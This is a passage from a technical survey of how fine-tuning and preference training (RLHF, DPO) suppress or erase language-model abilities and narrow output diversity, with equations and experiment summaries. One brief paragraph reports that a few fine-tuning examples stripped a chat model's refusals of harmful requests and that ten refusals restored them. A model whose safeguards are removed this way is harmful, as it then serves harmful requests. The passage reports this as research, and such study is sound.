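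They also tested small models that write children's stories to order. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they applied the last stage to a model pretrained on stories without twists. Before that stage, a classifier found twists in 12% of the control's stories, probably false alarms. Two of the six fine-tuned models also started at 12%, so they offer the fairest comparison. After 30 training steps, these two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The size of the advantage is uncertain because nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples.

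In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget whole skills. They trained it on 21 two-choice tasks, then retrained it on the same tasks with randomly chosen answers. Accuracy on new questions fell to chance (50%) on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but stayed at 86% on easy science questions. Even where accuracy had fallen to chance, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states could still pick out the right answers.

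Evidence from prompts is more mixed. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of instruction tasks and tracked the models' function vectors. To find a task's vector, they ran a model on prompts with solved examples, identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose outputs contributed most to the correct answer, and added up those heads' average outputs. They concluded that forgetting happens mainly because the model activates the wrong task function, while the old functions remain in place. The results for one Llama 2 model could support this, since its score on counting objects fell to 67% of its starting level and then rose to 122% two tasks later.

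Yet solved examples show a model which task to do about as clearly as any prompt can, and in this experiment they didn't help. In all 12 combinations of model and task sequence, the average score on four general benchmarks fell further when the prompt contained five examples than when it contained none. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, after a series of classification tasks, the score fell 19.6 points with five examples and 4.5 points with none. Fine-tuning may also have suppressed the ability to learn from examples, but if so, prompts alone can't show whether an ability is hidden or lost.

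### Facts that come back

Facts are easier to test than skills because researchers can invent them. Zheng and colleagues made up 200,000 people, each with six details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a question format but no new facts. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, then rose slowly to about 20%.

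To test whether the facts were still there, they took copies of the model from many points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The details were random, so nothing in the training half could reveal an answer in the test half. Recovered accuracy was still close to 100% after the first 150 steps, and 96% at the end of the second task. Only a few per cent of the facts had been lost, although ordinary accuracy suggested a loss of 80% or more.

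Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. Their measurements of the weights fit this account. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that these steps undid that training. Later steps changed them in largely different directions.

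If this is right, rehearsal only has to keep the old task in use, whereas the overwriting view implies that it must protect every fact separately. Keeping 20% of the old data for rehearsal gave 77% accuracy on the original people, and keeping 50% added only about four points. Freezing the network's lowest layers, without any old data, raised accuracy from 11% to 44%. Rehearsal on questions that the model generated itself reached only 19% because most of the questions were malformed, repeated or paired with invented facts, so this method evidently depends on the model being able to generate the old material accurately.

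They also report that a few fine-tuning examples eliminated a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, and that training on ten refusals restored them almost completely. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, since ten refusals might teach a capable model to refuse even if it had never done so before.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Zheng and colleagues showed that facts can survive a collapse in recall. Palit and colleagues offer a mechanism that explains both the collapse and the partial recovery that can follow. They worked it out in a network small enough to analyse, where each fact $i$ has an answer and a key, a vector that represents what the fact is about:

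$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the facts share. In a real model, the shared part might come from common wording such as "The hometown of ... is". The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales this to a fixed length (normalization), and converts the result into a probability for each answer. The network first learns two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of the vocabulary. It then trains only on new facts with answers from B's half.

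The collapse comes from the shared part of the keys. Each training step on a new fact also moves the hidden states of old facts, in proportion to how much their keys overlap. The parts particular to each fact barely overlap, so every old hidden state moves in nearly the same way:

$$\dot h_{\mathrm{old}}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\dot h_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the rate of change of an old fact's hidden state and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. At first the network spreads its guesses for the new facts over the whole vocabulary, but their correct answers all lie in one half. The average error pushes every hidden state towards that half, so answers from it outrank the correct answers for the facts in set A. The ranking of answers within set A's own half hardly changes, though. At the lowest point in the biography experiment,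 the model recalled only 12% of the corresponding facts, but the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of those facts.

The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a larger shared part shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the two parts are equally long and at right angles, rescaling makes the individual part about 29% shorter than it would be alone. Early in training, this shrinking lowers the loss because the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to right answers, and shrinking them raises the loss. Gradient descent then reduces the shared shift. The hidden states of the old facts have the same shift, so the network can recall those facts again.

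In the simplified equation for this process, the length $s$ of the shift grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

$$\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}-s\,\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$$

The individual part has length $\sigma$. The margin $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can select the right half of the vocabulary but not the right answer within it, so $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ soon falls to about zero. The shift then grows while $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ turns positive. Without normalization, the $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ term disappears, so nothing reverses the shift and the collapse is permanent.

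Erosion instead occurs because small accidental overlaps between keys also displace each old fact separately, and no comparable force reverses this. These displacements add up for as long as the new facts produce errors. When the small network got a fact from set A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as it gave the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

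Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in every batch and tested the rest. Rehearsal raised the lowest accuracy on these untrained facts from 17% to 50%, but raised final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Rehearsing a few facts counteracted the shared shift, which made the collapse in accuracy on the others less severe, but it did little to stop their erosion.

### Removing one direction from a real model's update

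To test whether this happens outside a network designed to produce it, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and tracked 422 facts, 87% of which it recalled beforehand. One run taught it about invented people with random employers and cities, and another about real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as a tracked old answer. Recall of the old facts dropped in both runs but recovered only in the run with invented people. They attribute the difference to a product's type being a clue to its maker, which keeps the shared direction useful, so training never removes it.

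They then took the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted its largest component, the single pattern that accounted for the most change. This left about 85% of a typical update, measured by squared size. The table shows the percentage of facts the model recalled before and after this edit.

| New facts | Fine-tuning steps | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, edited | New facts, unedited | New facts, edited |
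|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on recall of the old facts. In the product run, the edit restored 24 of the 32 points lost after 400 steps, so about three quarters of what seemed permanently lost had only been hidden.

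The edit also removed many of the new facts, so it might simply reverse the fine-tuning. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with an earlier, unedited version that recalled the same share of the new product facts, 34%. The edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one model, and the two sets of new facts differed in more than whether the subject hinted at the answer.

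During the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although training included none of them. This smaller observation fits the idea of a changed task particularly well. The model had initially missed 54 facts, and for 47 of these it already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer but below some continuation that wasn't an answer. Every fact that improved was among those 47, because training on documents full of stated facts had made the model more likely to state one.

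### Fast suppression and slow loss

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* compares how quickly fine-tuning changes networks' output and their internal representations. In its artificial grammar, every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. The fine-tuning strings contained only half of these expansions, though the networks were not penalized for using the others. The omitted expansions soon fell from half of those in the networks' output to almost none. But the networks still represented omitted and retained expansions of a symbol as equivalent, and an omitted expansion early in a string still helped them predict what came later. These internal representations began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

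Suppression and decay also responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. The number of steps until suppression was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the number until the representations decayed was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Steps that all push a weight in the same direction move it a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, whereas random steps move it about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The researchers infer that a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour and that accumulated noise damages the representations. Halving the learning rate would then double the time to suppression but quadruple the time to decay. The low learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ in Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning may partly explain why so many of their facts survived.

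Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed at the same rate. When they added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, the representations survived but the behaviour still disappeared. A developer who used such a penalty and looked only at outputs might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

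The researchers found a similar pattern in ordinary language. They pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after step 100. Until then, a little bilingual training brought French back immediately, whereas relearning was much slower afterwards. One hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining, so the period in which the model had stopped writing French but could still handle it internally was fairly short. In larger models trained to write code, the researchers saw a comparable gap between the loss of output and the internal deterioration only in some cases.

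### What the tests can show

These studies use several tests for a hidden ability, and a positive result means something different in each.

| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | The model can still do the task with its weights unchanged | Another prompt might work, or the ability may be out of reach of any prompt | Solved examples may teach the task |
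| A probe on internal states | The internal states contain relevant information | The information may be elsewhere or in a form the probe can't detect | The model may not use what the probe finds |
| Relearning speed against a control | The model retains something that speeds up learning | Deep suppression may be slow to undo | Retraining may teach the ability |
| Removing part of the weight update | That part of the update was blocking the ability | Some other part may be blocking it | The edit may merely reverse the tuning |

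The most direct evidence that an ability survives is a prompt that brings it back. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rewording or five solved examples could increase accuracy on supposedly removed knowledge more than tenfold. A failed prompt is much less informative. In the grammar experiment, the fine-tuned networks received the first half of a string, which contained deleted expansions, and wrote the rest. They almost never used a deleted expansion in the half they wrote, even though they could still interpret the ones they had been given.

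A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal states. If every probe fails, the information is probably absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, but success shows only that the states contain something correlated with the target. That paper discusses probes for truth that failed on negated statements, apparently because they had picked up a feature that only correlated with truth in the training examples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Even when a probe does find information in the states, the network may not use it, since *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode properties of a sentence that their task doesn't require. To find out whether a network uses a feature,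 researchers can alter it and see whether performance changes. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes this method, which resembles Palit and colleagues' edit.

The probe's training data matters too. In the grammar experiment, the researchers trained a probe only on retained expansions and tested it on deleted ones, so it couldn't have learned the deleted ones from its own training. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on correctly labelled examples of the task they had tried to remove, so some of its accuracy may come from that training.

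Retraining raises a similar problem. For facts, researchers can avoid it by keeping the test answers out of the retraining material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with facts that earlier training was supposed to have removed, and the models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Skills are harder to separate this way, because practising some sums improves performance on others. One alternative is to retrain on material that doesn't teach the skill. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), mathematical ability that had apparently disappeared returned after training on format alone.

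Relearning speed can also be compared with that of a control model that never had the ability, but the result depends on the control. A tuned model may relearn a skill faster than a network starting from random weights simply because it already knows the language. The bilingual experiment included a better control, a model pretrained only on the language that fine-tuning had kept. Suppression also slows relearning. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate.

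### Extending the view to preference tuning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from SFT or further next-token training, mostly on invented facts, artificial grammars and narrow tasks. Applying it to preference tuning is therefore an inference, and a stronger one for some abilities than for others.

Palit and colleagues' mechanism requires new examples that push hidden states in a common direction. Preference data that keeps rewarding the same tone and layout would plausibly do this. But such data is more like the product facts than the invented people, because the shared direction stays useful throughout training. If so, old abilities could stay hidden, without the spontaneous recovery seen in the biography experiments. Preference tuning also typically uses low learning rates, which should favour suppression over lasting damage if the grammar results carry over.

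In the grammar and bilingual experiments, the old behaviour was missing from the new data, whereas preference training with DPO also trains directly against rejected answers. Training against these answers could suppress some behaviours more deeply and make them slower to relearn, even if the underlying representations are intact.

Extending this view from facts to skills is even harder. Recalling a fact takes one lookup, but solving a mathematics problem may take twenty steps, all of which must be correct. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the model solves 82% of such problems. At 97% per step, it solves only 54%. A small real loss of ability could therefore cause a large drop in a benchmark score, with no hidden ability for a better prompt to recover.

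Users of a finished assistant can rephrase a question or add examples, but they can't retrain the model or subtract part of a weight update. A hidden ability that can be restored only by changing the weights is therefore unavailable to them in practice. So is a writing style that the model no longer adopts even when told to.

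## The view that narrowing is what the training objective asks for

When tuning overwrites or hides an ability, the loss is an accident. Loss of variety may instead result from the RLHF objective itself. The objective scores a whole distribution of answers, and the distribution with the best score is often much narrower than the one the model started with. In those cases, the model would narrow even with unlimited data, perfect optimization and no forgetting.

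### The optimum in closed form

Take a single prompt, and suppose for simplicity that preference training starts directly from the base model. With $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, the objective is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a distribution that multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward, with $Z$ rescaling the total to 1:

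$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. After substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective, the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the single best answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

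Suppose three answers have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Let $\beta=0.1$, so the inverse temperature $1/\beta$ is 10. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^{10}$, $e^{8}$ and $e^{5}$ and rescaling gives new probabilities of about 0.936, 0.063 and 0.001. The average reward rises from 0.890 to 0.987, and the KL penalty offsets only 0.031 of that gain. The chance of seeing the third answer in ten samples falls from 65% to 1%. Confidence in the first answer rises from 60% to 94%, which is a mistake if raters liked that answer but it is no more likely to be true. Measurements show that models do become overconfident.

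Yet nothing has been forgotten, because dividing the new probabilities by the same exponentials and rescaling would restore the old ones exactly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps a nonzero probability for every answer the starting model could give, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few answers. But an answer's probability could be as low as 0.001, so the guarantee does little for a user who samples ten answers.

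GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare answers in pairs, which removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely before training makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usual in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. A correct method that the base model rarely used therefore stays rare relative to one it used often.

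The formula can also widen a distribution. If $\beta$ is 0.1, two answers with base probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about equally likely when the rarer one's reward is 0.22 higher. Whether the optimum is narrow depends on the size of $\beta$ and on whether answers that were already common get higher rewards.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

The rewards in RLHF come from people who disagree with each other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the optimum exaggerates whichever side is larger. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, a well-fitted reward model satisfies $\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=p$, which means that $e^{r(y)-r(y')}=p/(1-p)$. Putting this into the optimum gives

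$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equal probability. If 80% of raters prefer the first and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, and the model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. With a 55% majority, it gives the first answer 88% of the time, and with an exact tie the two answers remain equally likely. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 52% majority leads the model to give the first answer 99.97% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already named the extreme case "preference collapse" and traced it to the KL penalty.

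Whether exaggerating the majority preference is a fault depends on why raters disagree. In HH-RLHF, the preference data that Kim and colleagues used, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. If so, the exaggeration filters out mistakes, as taking a vote would, but on a contested political question it removes a view that many people hold.

The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts:

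$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=\beta\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability more widely. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is larger when the model gives answers that the starting model found unlikely. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, which changes the optimum to

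$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$ and two answers that the starting model finds equally likely, an 80/20 split among raters stays 80/20. In the example with three answers, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 and raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 gives probabilities of 0.773, 0.201 and 0.026. Raising $\alpha$ in this way amounts to using a higher sampling temperature for whole answers. The ordinary temperature setting flattens the choice of each token separately, and the small errors this causes can add up to nonsense.

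Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and with their method. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality, and in all nine pairings their method gave a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures. Their method also found more solutions to hard mathematics problems over many attempts, though DPO did better on easy and medium ones. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose, and the best results came with $\alpha$ well below 1.

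Changing only the objective changed how varied the outputs were, as this view predicts. But flattening a distribution adds variety regardless of what narrowed it, so the experiment can't show that the KL penalty caused the narrowing.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Variety could shrink even among answers that are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters prefer text that is familiar and predictable, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for being likely under the base model, along with noise that doesn't affect the ranking:

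$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $a$ raises the base probabilities to a power above 1. If $a$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and the probabilities of three equally good answers change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022.

To look for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $a$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using another large base model, GLM 4.5.

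This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much narrowing it causes. Raters may prefer the more predictable of two equally correct answers because it is clearer. The measurement also used likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the power for an answer of $n$ tokens is $1+a/(\beta n)$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $a=0.57$, that is 6.7 for a one-token answer, such as the name of a US state, but only about 1.06 for an answer of 100 tokens. So the bias might explain why a model keeps naming the same state, but not why its stories resemble each other.

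*Verbalized Sampling* recovers diversity by changing the prompt, with no training. In one example, a model asked for a joke about coffee five separate times told the same joke each time. When asked for five jokes along with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. In creative writing, prompts of this kind increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Since the weights hadn't changed, the model must still have had at least that much variety available. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models can describe and what they sample. On prompts that called for a uniform choice among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the leading option was ahead by more than 14 units of log-probability, or odds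 of over a million to one, which no permitted temperature setting can undo.

### Where training departs from the optimum

Real training doesn't reach the optimum, and some narrowing happens along the way. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers received a reward of 1, so the optimum keeps them in the same ratio as in the base model. In all but one of the standard runs, however, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The others evidently settled on 2, which isn't optimal for any value of $\beta$. A likely cause is luck early in training, since each rewarded sample makes the same answer more likely next time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward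 causes this kind of collapse, and that poor exploration or weak regularization can't fully explain it.

A network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for any other. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal distribution approaches the base model restricted to valid answers, which can be quite varied. Suppose a network can reach only two distributions. One is varied, gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model. The other is narrow, with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 4. At $\beta=0.1$, the varied one scores 0.90 on the objective and the narrow one 0.59. At $\beta=0.001$, the narrow one scores higher, 0.986 against 0.950. Training then collapses onto the narrow distribution because the network can't represent the ideal one, even though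 the ideal one is varied.

This bears on a dispute about the KL penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe the usual form of the penalty as "mode-seeking" and argue that other measures of divergence could limit both the narrowing and the forgetting. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that the mode-seeking intuition holds only for models too rigid to match their target, and that reversing the direction of the penalty can also produce a narrow optimum. How closely large networks can match their target is an open question.

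If the objective is at fault, a different objective should help. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the starting model finds unlikely. For every answer above a quality threshold, they replace the reward with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $z$ is the most likely of the good answers. In the optimum, the extra term exactly cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers become equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers almost equally often. The results on open-ended chat prompts were less clear. Ordinary reinforcement learning had barely reduced the number of distinct answers there (from 4.01 to 3.88, with a standard error of about 0.25), and the new reward raised it to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. A measure of difference in meaning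 fell from 0.220 to 0.192 under ordinary training, and the new reward didn't restore it.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports larger gains from rewarding an answer for differing from the others, provided it passes a quality threshold. Across 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 40 distinct shades, up from 18. Its average score on seven general benchmarks also rose by 10.3 points, so increasing variety need not reduce ability. However, some of the variety comes from the prompts, because the method assigns the model a different role number for different answers.

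### Which stage of training narrows a model

If preference objectives cause most of the narrowing, variety should fall mainly when preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this on Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. The Think version went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct version went through the same stages, but with examples from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero versions were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

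They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average) | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

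In the Think version, almost all the loss of diversity came before training used a preference objective. In Instruct, DPO accounted for about a third of the loss. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, and its broader examples raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Fine-tuning by imitation can evidently widen a model's answers as well as narrow them.

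A broader form of the view can account for this. The SFT loss is smallest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training examples. If two closely related teachers wrote those examples, a perfectly trained model will be as narrow as the teachers. Minimizing the loss still narrows the model, but because of the choice of examples rather than the reward or the KL penalty. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that SFT anchored to annotations of the training data produced more varied stories than standard SFT at every temperature tested.

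The reinforcement learning results fit the closed-form optimum poorly. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), so the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answers. Yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity, and the Think model gained a little. Training probably stopped far from the optimum. The RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, so some of their diversity consisted of wrong answers.

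Losing wrong answers is desirable. To estimate how much of the narrowing this explains, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, 83% of the loss of diversity remained. The share remaining was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems and under 10% on another. Stories have no correct answer to filter by. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of their variety on story prompts, and a model acting as judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

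On the same story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who counted only distinct phrases would have seen an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to test whether the reasoning format was restricting the answers. This lowered accuracy but didn't restore diversity.

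This evidence comes from one model family at one size, and the versions differ in more than the breadth of their data. It shows that preference training needn't be the main cause, but other families may lose more at that stage.

### Models that are too varied

Some tuned models have the opposite fault and vary their answers too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with the people it is supposed to imitate. It divides the chance that two independent answers from the model to the same prompt match by the same chance for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. In the example with three answers, the chance of a match rises from 0.46 to 0.88, a ratio of 1.9 relative to the base model.

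They tested four small chat models from Google and Alibaba on three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the structure of two programs was, both Google models were too uniform and both Alibaba models were too varied. (One model's starting figure covers only 986 of the 2,647 problems.)

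Ordinary SFT on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of that level on every survey. But small amounts of data could move a model away from the human level. The model that had started closest reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the mismatch. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's, and $C$ the chance that two answers match, then

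$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]}$$

A model that has learned the human distribution well must have close to the same variety. This result applies to imitation, and doesn't guarantee similar variety when the objective has a different target, as RLHF's does. The experiments also don't measure what preference training did to the four models, because they don't compare them with their base versions. A model could be less varied than its base version and still more varied than human programmers.

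### What rehearsal can change

The RLHF objective is an average over prompts. A sufficiently flexible model can adjust its answers to each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own optimum, which depends only on the rewards, the starting probabilities and $\beta$. Adding a loss on old web text changes the optimum only for contexts that occur in that text. If the assistant prompt in the example never occurs there, its optimum is still 0.936, 0.063 and 0.001, however heavily the developer weights the old text. Rehearsal could therefore preserve how the model handles web pages without making its chat answers any less narrow.

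Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so continued training on pretraining text might also affect chat answers somewhat. The Winogender results for InstructGPT are consistent with a limited effect, because mixing in pretraining data fully restored the entropy only with a bare prompt, which resembles web text.

Rehearsal does change the optimum if it covers the assistant prompts themselves. Suppose the developer adds a next-token loss on the base model's own answers to the example prompt, with the same weight as the KL penalty. The optimal probabilities become 0.811, 0.164 and 0.025, and the average reward falls from 0.987 to 0.955. Doubling $\beta$ would have a similar effect, giving 0.835, 0.154 and 0.011. Both changes restore some variety but lower the average reward.

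Researchers can test this account. It predicts that tuning changes the log-probability ratio of any two answers to a prompt by their reward gap divided by $\beta$. If that ratio regularly changes for answers with equal rewards in full-sized assistants, as it did in the experiment with 1 and 2, the optimum is not what narrows the assistants' answers. For DPO, this test needs a separately fitted reward model, because DPO defines its implicit reward by that same ratio. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model to the same average reward, one of them with rehearsal only on old web text. If the copy with rehearsal gave clearly more varied answers to assistant prompts, and the result held for several models, much of the narrowing would be due to forgetting.

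## The view that well-run training forgets little

On this view, large losses come mainly from poor choices, such as narrow data, a high learning rate or a model that is too small. A model trained without these mistakes should lose little, with or without rehearsal. The earliest evidence comes from work on RLHF in 2022, but most comes from later comparisons of released models and from experiments with reinforcement learning.

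### Early results at Anthropic

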